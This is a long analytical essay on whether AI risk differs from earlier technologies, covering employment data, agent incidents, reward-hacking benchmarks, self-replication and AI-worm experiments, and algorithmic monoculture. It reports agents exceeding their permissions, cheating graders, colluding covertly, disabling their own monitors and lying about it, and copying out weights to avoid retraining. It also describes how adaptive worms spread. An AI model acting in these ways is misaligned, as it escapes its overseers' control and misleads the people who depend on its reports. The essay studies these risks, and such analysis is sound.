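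Job losses from AI have been small so far. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The count misses jobs that companies left unfilled and may include some that they would have cut anyway. Goldman's model, which tries to capture the net effect in the affected industries, put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, quotes Goldman's August finding that the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", although Goldman reported in a later memo that they were spreading to finance and telecommunications.

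The slow pace may not last. Goldman expects AI to eventually displace one worker in eleven. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that companies have historically waited for recessions to make layoffs from automation, so several quiet years could end abruptly. But managers have overestimated the cuts before. In last year's McKinsey survey, about twice as many respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce as now report that it did.

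These figures count against predictions of immediate mass unemployment, but they hardly help to decide whether Narayanan and Kapoor or the AI Futures Project is right. Even if AI were about to transform AI research inside a few laboratories, most restaurants, schools and building firms would look the same as they do now.

### Why slow adoption is weak evidence of safety

The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised the normal-technology essay as one of the best and wisest pieces of writing on AI. In May 2026 American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, as the thesis would predict. But Thompson doubted that the comparison with earlier technologies extends to danger, since cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

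In their reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe Thompson's main worries as cyberattacks, biological weapons, and abilities that emerge in AI systems without their developers' knowledge. They concede that attackers can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt the technology, so their case about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

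Nuclear technology shows how far the two speeds can differ. The United States destroyed Hiroshima three weeks after the first nuclear test, but nuclear power took about forty years to reach 15% of the world's electricity. Nuclear physics had almost no effect on the economy in 1945, so its economic effect was a poor measure of its danger.

Because economic statistics add up everyone's activity, they can miss the risk of a catastrophe that a single user could cause. Suppose 1,000 companies could adopt a risky AI system and 990 of them wait. With 1% adoption, the effect on the economy would be too small to notice. But if each of the ten adopters had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that year, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10%. Caution would still have helped a great deal, because a disaster would have been almost certain if all 1,000 had adopted the system.

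Slow adoption protects people mainly from harms that require widespread dependence on AI, such as a fault in a system that runs most of the world's hospitals. It protects them much less from a single attacker or a system that escapes the laboratory that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize in their original essay that a system could escape, but they treat this as a form of misalignment, which they consider the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

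Kapoor and Narayanan offer some evidence that defenders can keep up with attackers who use AI. Automated tools that anyone could download have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders made good use of these tools, partly because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. A biological attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill that AI can't simply supply, and each of these requirements gives defenders a chance to intervene.

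People who compare AI to the internet admit that the internet's early years were difficult. For a time, attackers had such an advantage that fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Defenders recovered, as they usually have after a new technology gave attackers an advantage. A similar period with AI would be tolerable only if people could recover from the worst attack or accident, as the websites did.

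## Does AI differ because it can act on its own?

In July 2026, a group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI, which was testing the agents, called this the first known autonomous cyberattack by AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In the internet's early years, people chose which websites to attack, and electric wires and vaccines never acted on their own, so agency is the most obvious candidate for what distinguishes AI from these technologies.

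### Degrees of agency

A thermostat has a target temperature and one way of reaching it, and its designer chose both. A chess program also has a goal that people chose, but it finds moves its programmers never thought of. It can still only move pieces on a board. An AI agent that spends a day on an instruction such as "make this website faster" has much more freedom. It has to work out what the instruction means, divide the job into steps, use whatever software it can reach and try another approach if one fails, none of which requires consciousness or feelings.

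In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre separates autonomy of this kind from generality and intelligence. He described the systems of the time as capable but narrow, general but in need of constant supervision, or autonomous but limited in scope. He thinks people are so effective because they combine all three properties. The agents of 2026 also combine them, though unevenly.

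The argument that agency makes ruin more likely is that an agent can search for the weaknesses people haven't fixed. Suppose a bridge has ten weak points, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance of a collapse is nearly 10%, and repairing nine of the weak points lowers it to 1%. Every repair helps because it doesn't make the remaining weak points more likely to fail. But an agent that keeps searching until it finds an opening may need only one, so closing the other nine may only delay it.

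Delay can still help, because an agent that searches for openings may give itself away. If each attempt has a 10% chance of alerting somebody, ten attempts have a 65% chance of alerting somebody at least once. Being noticed helps only if the people who notice can stop the agent.

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) makes the stronger claim that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to their users. A better spreadsheet lets a manager do more, but a manager who hands all hiring to an agent may get more done while deciding less. Aguirre says that to have meaningful control of a system, people must be able to understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not keep this control over a superintelligence, partly because control is adversarial and the superintelligence would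 be faster and better at strategy.

Delegation alone doesn't have this result. Company owners hand most decisions to managers and can still dismiss them. Aguirre's conclusion holds only if the agent resists and can win, and current agents would lose. But the third of his five conditions, limits on behavior, already fails fairly often.

### What agents did in 2026

OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models in September 2026, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports 19 cases by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI found out about them months later.

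OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases as critical. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had at first refused its request. The question of whether this was ethical appeared repeatedly in its written reasoning. In the other, a model looking up public data ended up changing live systems. In a third case, a model completed a task by paying from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet, after reasoning that the owner had in effect abandoned the money.

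Several agents also escaped the closed environments in which companies test them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that, before the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that Anthropic agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI disclosed more escapes on the same day. According to Constantin (2026) in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, one agent faked identities to plant malware and another broke into a real website.

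Two OpenAI agents weakened the systems that watch for misbehavior. On October 3, an agent repairing a testing system switched off alerts to the company's security team, treating an earlier instruction not to send messages as permission. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed its monitor while moving a program, then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

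These incidents show that AI has agency in the relevant sense. The agents pursued goals through many steps, using methods that nobody had specified and that their developers did not want.

### How often agents cheat

Published incidents don't show how common such behavior is, because companies choose what to disclose and miss some of what happens. Tests give a better idea. *Reward hacking* is cheating in which an agent gets credit for a task without properly doing it, or does it in a way that crosses an obvious line. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

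| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The exact order is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating. This somewhat supports Yann LeCun's view that engineers will make AI safe by fixing its faults.

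A low rate of cheating is less reassuring when people use agents constantly. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of tasks, there would be a 55% chance of at least one instance in 100 tasks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such cheating is a warning about work where more is at stake. The worry is reasonable, but minor cheating doesn't always predict serious cheating, just as many people who exaggerate their expense claims would never commit robbery.

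AISI found that every leading model it tested tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations without being prompted to. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the language model it used to detect cheating may have missed some. It also warned that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed the same, because more capable models may find cheats that are more damaging and harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

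Unlike bridges, AI agents can learn from one another's failures, so rejecting one agent's bad work does not necessarily keep others from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents, using six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem (70%) than agents who had seen no earlier work (32%).

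### Learning to please the grader

AI models may learn to cheat during training. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, thinks OpenAI's agents had probably been rewarded for cheating that the grader did not detect.

A model could learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. These are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership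 prefers honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding job that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model followed only the leadership's preferences, the first copy would keep the promise more often than the second, whereas if it followed the grader, the first copy would break it more often.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run.

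| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Whether the later version behaved honestly depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. The researchers saw a similar trend in trivial matters of coding style unrelated to honesty, although its strength varied from test to test. In a separate experiment, they compared an ordinary model with a version trained in reward hacking. The ordinary model shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, and the trained version by 86.

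These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they are not the models customers used, and one training run is a small sample. Still, the study shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model that looks obedient for the wrong reason. It also makes low cheating scores harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognized such experiments as tests and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

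### What ruin would still require

OpenAI says the October incidents may be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too eager to finish the job, but it admits it has no satisfying explanation yet. Most of the other evidence fits this reading. The agents broke rules to get data, complete a payment or raise a score while doing work that people had given them. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collected 3,607 complaints users had posted online, and its software classified 43% of them as overeagerness and only 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are probably more likely to post dramatic ones.

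The blogger TheZvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thinks this kind of persistence is the problem. He sees it as an early form of instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different goals tend to use the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding interference. An agent could remove a monitor that is in its way without disliking it.

He is right that an innocent goal does not guarantee innocent means. But an agent that breaks a rule to finish a job has no further reason to break rules once the job is done. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* reserves the term takeover-seeking for systems that choose a plan partly because they predict it will lead to a takeover, and it assumes that a rational system would do so only if it had a realistic chance of success. None of the incidents described above comes close to that. For incidents like these to lead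 to ruin, an agent would need aims that outlast its task, the ability to hide them, and enough power to win.

There is little evidence so far that AI models have lasting aims. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding changes to itself. The second kind would be far more dangerous because it would have no reason to behave once the grader stopped watching, but their experiment cannot show which kind a model is.

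AI agents have already concealed their actions, though crudely. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived somebody. In five of them, the deception could have survived a closer look. METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That conclusion is less reassuring after OpenAI's October cases, in which two agents did weaken their monitoring. OpenAI also took months to notice many of its earlier incidents, and even monitoring that could catch every case is of little help if it isn't applied everywhere.

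Current agents fall furthest short in power. METR judges that some incidents approached the severity needed to start a minimal "rogue deployment", an AI system running outside its developer's control. Keeping one running against a determined effort to shut it down appears to be well beyond what agents have shown they can do.

### Companies, armies and animals

Machines that act on their own are new, but people have long dealt with companies, armies and animals that do. Companies pursue profit through plans that no lawmaker chose, and they often find a way around new rules. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had cheated on official emissions tests with diesel cars that ran cleanly during the tests and released far more pollution on the road. Armies plan against people who are trying to stop them. Animals escape from enclosures, and some need many generations of breeding before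 they are safe to live with.

This helps the case for agency as a distinguishing feature in one way. A fair feature should go with danger outside AI, and armies and companies have done great harm, including much of the harm from asbestos and leaded petrol. Societies surround them with courts, auditors and elected governments, which nobody thought necessary for light bulbs. (Something can also adapt to a defense without agency, as bacteria do when they become resistant to an antibiotic.)

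But companies and armies have been around for centuries without ending civilization, partly because they consist of people. Employees leak documents, soldiers refuse orders, and even ruthless generals need a habitable world. Stanislav Petrov was part of a military system and still doubted its alarm. A group of AI agents might contain no such dissenters, and Vaid's experiments suggest that bad behavior can spread quite easily from one agent to its teammates. Developers can often read an agent's reasoning, though, which nobody can do with a general. Højmark and colleagues caution that models can act on beliefs they never write down.

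Armies and companies also face rivals of roughly equal strength. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often settle into arrangements short of conquest or extermination when they can hurt each other. *Precedents for the unprecedented* argues that a much smarter and better organized newcomer with little to fear usually remakes its surroundings to suit itself, and that the earlier inhabitants cannot undo the result. Which case applies to AI depends on whether it can outplan people, so its ability to act on its own doesn't settle the question.

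### Power without agency

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the main danger is the power that superintelligent AI would confer, "whether that power is then wielded by humans or by out-of-control machines". He thinks that arguments about whether machines will escape human control miss this danger. If some cheap and simple technology could kill most of humanity, AI that speeds up science might find it much sooner, and a single group could then use it. He calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin" and says nobody yet knows of one.

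Nielsen gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s and released nerve gas. Police later found enough of the gas to kill over four million people, but the attacks killed only dozens. He worries that AI would supply the competence that such groups have lacked.

Nielsen does not deny that AI could escape control, and he rejects the reply that people would never give machines that much authority. Trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which American markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its nuclear missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Nielsen describes the launch as automatic, although according to other accounts a few officers in a bunker would make the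 final decision. Either way, such a system needs hardly more agency than a thermostat, and it would be dangerous because of the missiles.

So people who don't believe machines will rebel could still have reason to fear ruin from AI. But AI looks less unusual if it can't act on its own. Nielsen accepts that his worry is about scientific knowledge in general, which produced nuclear weapons from the same physics that gave us modern medicine and materials. He also accepts that people have overcome the early problems of thousands of inventions as they arose, and he expects this to keep working with AI in the short term. His case for ruin therefore depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists and whether AI would find it before people had built a defense, and nobody can check either at present.

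Agency would also make his scenario worse. Very few people want to end the world, and most of those who do are bad at planning. With an AI system that only answers questions, they would still have to do the work themselves, but an agent could do much of it for them.

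## Can AI spread by itself, and would its failures be worldwide?

One misbehaving program could become a much bigger problem if it copies itself or if businesses around the world depend on it. People can stop an agent that runs on one computer by switching the computer off. That doesn't work if the agent has started copies of itself on thousands of other computers, and switching off a system that half the world's businesses rely on would be very costly.

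### What it takes to spread

A language model is mostly a very large file of weights, the numbers set during training. Any computer can copy a file, but the copy is harmless unless something runs it. To spread by itself, a model must also pay for or break into another computer, then run the copy there along with the software that lets it act as an agent. The copy must then survive people's attempts to remove it.

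Software could spread by itself and cause widespread failures long before modern AI. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a computer worm. Because of a design mistake, it infected the same machines repeatedly until they became extremely slow. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, and administrators needed days to remove it. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* describes it as the cautionary example among experimental worms.

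Later worms did far more damage. In 2017 WannaCry locked hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's hospitals, and NotPetya cost more than $10 billion. But *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) says that every such worm has carried a fixed set of attacks, so people could stop it by repairing a few known flaws. A worm that runs on a language model could instead look for weaknesses in each computer and try another attack if the first fails.

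### Tests of replication

Early tests of whether AI can copy itself used an easy task. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told each of two AI systems to start a copy of itself on the computer it was already using. In ten trials each, a system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded five times and one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded nine times. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own model in response to a possible software conflict.

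The same group then tested whether 32 models could copy themselves to a separate device that they could already access. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 succeeded. One of the 11 had only 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a personal computer. None of these systems had to pay for a computer or break into one.

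RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks from Britain's AI Security Institute, also covers those steps but tests them separately. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were better at getting money and computing power than at starting copies on the new machines and keeping access to them. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. If each of four steps had a 60% chance of success, for example, the whole sequence would succeed only 13% of the time.

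In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues tested hacking and self-replication together. They told each AI agent to do both and gave it the address of the target, a web application with one simple flaw and no defenses.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model's | 6% |
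| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model's | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model's | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model's | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights instead of their own because their developers keep those on company servers. Qwen is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it.

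The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. But the success rate usually fell from one target to the next. For the larger Qwen model, it was 19% on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

### A worm that adapts

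Guan and colleagues released a worm in a sealed imitation of a company network with 33 machines, including servers, office computers and smart devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that most AI systems need. They ran the experiment 15 times, for a week each time. On average, the worm put working copies of itself on about 20 of the 33 machines, and some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

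The worm gained full control in 44% of its attempts and installed a working copy on 88% of the machines it controlled. These rates suggest that nearly 40% of attempts led to a new copy. In *Import AI 467*, Clark arrived at about 37% by multiplying slightly different figures for each step.

The test conditions made it easier for the worm to spread. The researchers gave it ready-made tools for copying itself, because the model made too many errors without them, and supplied technical information that a small model lacks. Every machine had at least one flaw and could connect to all the others, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. In the main experiment, a shared pool of GPUs ran the model, so the worm didn't need to set it up on captured machines. When the researchers tested that step separately, it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly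 told Fortune (2026) that AI-driven spread is "a real and growing capability", but pointed out that these targets were deliberately vulnerable.

The best evidence of adaptation came from three extra machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Using published descriptions of those flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Many organizations take months to install fixes, and WannaCry and NotPetya both exploited a flaw months after a fix for it was released.

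### Has it happened outside a test?

Nobody appears to have reported an AI model spreading its own weights from computer to computer outside an experiment. Agents have escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems, but an escaped agent still depends on the developer's servers unless it sets up a copy elsewhere. Criminals have taken a step toward self-spreading AI with malware that generates its own commands as it runs, which Google described in May (The Hacker News, 2026).

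In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed had conflicting results. Their review covers systems released up to mid-2025. The later experiments settle part of the question by showing that some models can now replicate against easy targets when people tell them to and give them suitable tools.

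It is less clear whether a model would try to spread without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus took an opportunity to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, and in 0.5% of trials without such training. For now, a person who deliberately releases an AI worm seems more likely to cause trouble than a model that escapes without human direction.

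Companies have relaxed their rules on autonomous replication as AI has become more capable of it. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic no longer treats it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

### When do copies multiply?

A worm grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists use the same rule for diseases. For a worm,

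*R* = attempts before removal × chance that an attempt succeeds

The worm spreads only if *R*, the average number of new copies each copy leaves, is above 1. At the success rate of nearly 40% in the imitation company, a copy that made two attempts would leave about 0.8 new copies, and the worm would die out. With five attempts it would leave about two, and the number of copies would double each generation. At 6%, the rate on the third target in the chain, a copy would need at least 17 attempts for the worm to spread.

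Defenders can therefore stop a worm without blocking every attack, provided they find copies quickly enough. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In ten days a copy could make 240 one-hour attempts, enough for about 14 new copies even if only 6% succeeded. But it would first have to find that many targets as easy as the one in the test. Guan and colleagues' worm was much slower, because the model had to answer hundreds of queries for each target. It took about five days to reach half of its small network, whereas worms with fixed attacks can spread far faster.

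### The hardware limit

A copy of an AI model needs a computer that can run it, much as a bacterium needs food. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to real-world spread is probably finding machines that have suitable GPUs and are exposed and vulnerable. Few servers on the internet meet these conditions. The owners of expensive chips also have good reason to notice when someone else is using them, and can switch the chips off.

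The limit is strictest for the most capable models. An agent running on one would first have to steal its own weights from its developer and might then need many specialized chips working together. A few data centers with that much spare capacity would be far easier to watch than a billion home computers.

Smaller models weaken this protection. The Qwen3.6-27B model that Air and colleagues used ran on one GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and it could fit on the best home graphics cards. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an October 2026 paper by Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic, suggests that small models may be only months away from spreading among cheap devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion weights got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware.

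Models with up to 30 billion weights could already do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, could complete the whole sequence in a simplified test. The test left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

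They warn that such a worm would have no central point to shut off, although it might take days to double. If it doubled every three days, it would take two months to grow from one device to a million. People would have time to respond, but the owner of an infected oven may never find out, and many cheap devices are never fixed. The worm Conficker, which appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later.

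Conficker also shows that a worm can persist for years without causing a catastrophe. A million infected internet-connected ovens running a small model could steal passwords or overwhelm websites, but they would probably be much worse at planning than a single data center running the best model. Nick Szabo suspects that living replicators can't both grow fast and live anywhere. AI has shown a similar tradeoff so far, since the models that could run almost anywhere are among the weakest.

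Engineers can get around this trade-off to some extent. In Guan and colleagues' design, weak devices send their queries to a captured machine with a GPU, so a larger model can operate through even a smart device. The trade-off also changes each year as small models become able to do what only large ones could do before. People therefore can't rely on scarce hardware to limit AI's spread in the way that engineers in 1889 could rely on an electric current to stop where its path ended.

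### One model, many users

Organizations that use the same tool can all fail together, even when nothing spreads by itself. Suppose that 100 hospitals each use a different diagnostic tool, and each tool independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given week. On average, one hospital has a failure each week, and nearby hospitals can take its patients. The chance that ten or more fail in the same week is less than one in 10 million. If all 100 use the same tool, each hospital still has a failure once every 100 weeks on average, but they all have it in the same week.

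Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop variety across a region. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the first formal treatment to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared rule can look like the best choice to each user and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgments would. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the concern grew when companies began building many products on the same few base models, because a fault in a base model can reappear in every product built on it.

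Consulting several copies of one model gives much less protection than it seems to. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents forecast the answers to 50 questions. The correlation between two copies' errors, written ρ, was about 0.68, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. The number of independent forecasters that *N* copies are worth is

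*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a million would be worth only about 1.5. A market of ten copies answered 68% of the questions correctly, no better than the 70% that one agent got alone. Across model families, the correlation ranged from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral.

Different companies' models may share errors too. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, describes a growing number of studies in which separately trained models gave strikingly similar answers. But Jo argues that nobody can say whether models agree too much without first deciding how often independent models would agree. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and no model gets them wrong, while each model fails 40% of the hard ones. Two unrelated models will then both fail on 8% of the questions, because the same questions are hard for both.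 That is twice the 4% one would get by multiplying their overall failure rates of 20%.

Jo's point matters more for deciding whether to blame the developers than for judging the danger, because a hospital that has lost its diagnostic tool is no better off if its neighbors lost theirs for an innocent reason.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The clearest recent example of a worldwide failure came from a faulty software update, not from AI models acting on their own. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent the update to customers around the world, and their Windows computers began to crash. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

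Central control caused the failure but also helped end it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected every computer that had not yet installed it. But many crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand, often one at a time. Most were working again within about a week.

AI companies are better placed to make this kind of repair, because their best models run on their own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and within days withdrew it for everyone at once, without anyone having to visit users' computers. But somebody has to notice a fault before it can be repaired. Crashing computers are hard to miss, but if a model gave slightly bad medical advice everywhere, doctors might take years to discover it, as they did with the harm from asbestos.

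Nobody can recall an open-weight model in the same way. Its developer can publish a corrected version, but people who have downloaded the old one may keep using it, and an AI worm would keep running it. Organizations that run their own copies are safer from one company's bad update, but a flaw shared by all the copies is harder to fix.

### Did older technologies have this feature?

Failures in power grids can spread across a region but not the whole world, because no grid is global. In July 2012, a failure in northern India spread from one part of the grid to the next and cut off power in areas where more than 600 million people lived. Operators restored most of the power within about a day.

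Finance comes closer to being linked worldwide. Before the 2008 crisis, banks in many countries held similar mortgage investments and judged them with similar risk models, so they got into trouble together. World economic output shrank in 2009. Recovery took years in some countries, but the factories, farms and skilled workers were still there.

The internet's designers wanted it to keep working when parts failed, but many of its users now depend on a few large companies. In October 2021 an error during maintenance disconnected Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which together had about three billion users, for roughly six hours. The repair took longer because the engineers' tools depended on the network that had gone down.

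AI therefore shares its global coupling with technologies that nearly everyone is glad to have. This coupling makes failures larger, but none of those technologies' failures came close to causing ruin, because people could still make repairs and most of the physical equipment was intact.

AI could extend this coupling because power companies, banks and hospitals could all use the same model, and a single fault in it could affect all of them directly. A grid failure or banking crisis, by contrast, starts in one industry and then spreads to others. Most workplaces don't depend on AI that heavily yet. If that changes, people may also lose the skills and older systems they would need to manage without AI.

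Self-propagation could make this worse by weakening the protection that comes from differences between systems. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed only Windows computers, and WannaCry spread only among Windows machines. A worm that can work out how to attack an unfamiliar device would not be limited to one kind of system. It could also react to attempts to remove it, which the faults behind the CrowdStrike and Facebook outages could not do.

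## Can AI outplan the people who would have to stop it?

A worm that reacts to attempts to remove it is a serious threat only if it reacts better than the people removing it. Earlier hazards couldn't react this way. Health workers eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, largely by finding each outbreak and vaccinating everyone nearby. The virus could not learn of their plans or hide until they left. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception because governments plan their use, but opposing governments plan about as well.

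Agency, self-propagation and global coupling make a failure larger or harder to stop, but people who can outthink a system can usually still find a way to stop it. Superhuman strategy would remove this advantage, so it matters more than the other proposed features. Electricity, vaccines and recombinant DNA clearly had no strategy, but it is harder to say how close AI has come to planning better than the best organized groups of people.

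### The second-species argument

The research group AI Impacts includes a "second species argument" in its list of arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence. The argument is that people dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better. Gorillas, for example, are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on human decisions. If another species thought and coordinated better than people, it would come to dominate them in the same way, and AI will in effect be such a species.

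AI Impacts also lists objections. One is that elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but have not dominated them. Another is that human power may come less from individual brains than from culture, which lets people store knowledge and pass it on. This second objection is not very reassuring, because AI models learn from an enormous amount of that stored knowledge.

The list also includes an objection to a closely related argument, that very competent agents with the wrong goals would gain control of the future. Corporations are more competent than any individual and often have goals that conflict with the public's. If the argument applies to them too, it implies that they should have taken over the world, which they have not.

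The best answer is that a corporation is itself an organized group of people, so it can't plan better than the best of such groups. Companies with a large advantage in money, weapons and organization sometimes did take over. The East India Company came to rule much of India, with a private army at one time twice the size of Britain's. But the British government could still overrule the company, and took over its territory in 1858. India became independent in 1947, as most colonies eventually did.

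History is therefore much stronger evidence that superior strategy leads to domination than that domination leads to ruin. But colonial rulers, like companies and armies, depended on people who could refuse to cooperate, and an AI system might not depend on such people.

### Closed problems

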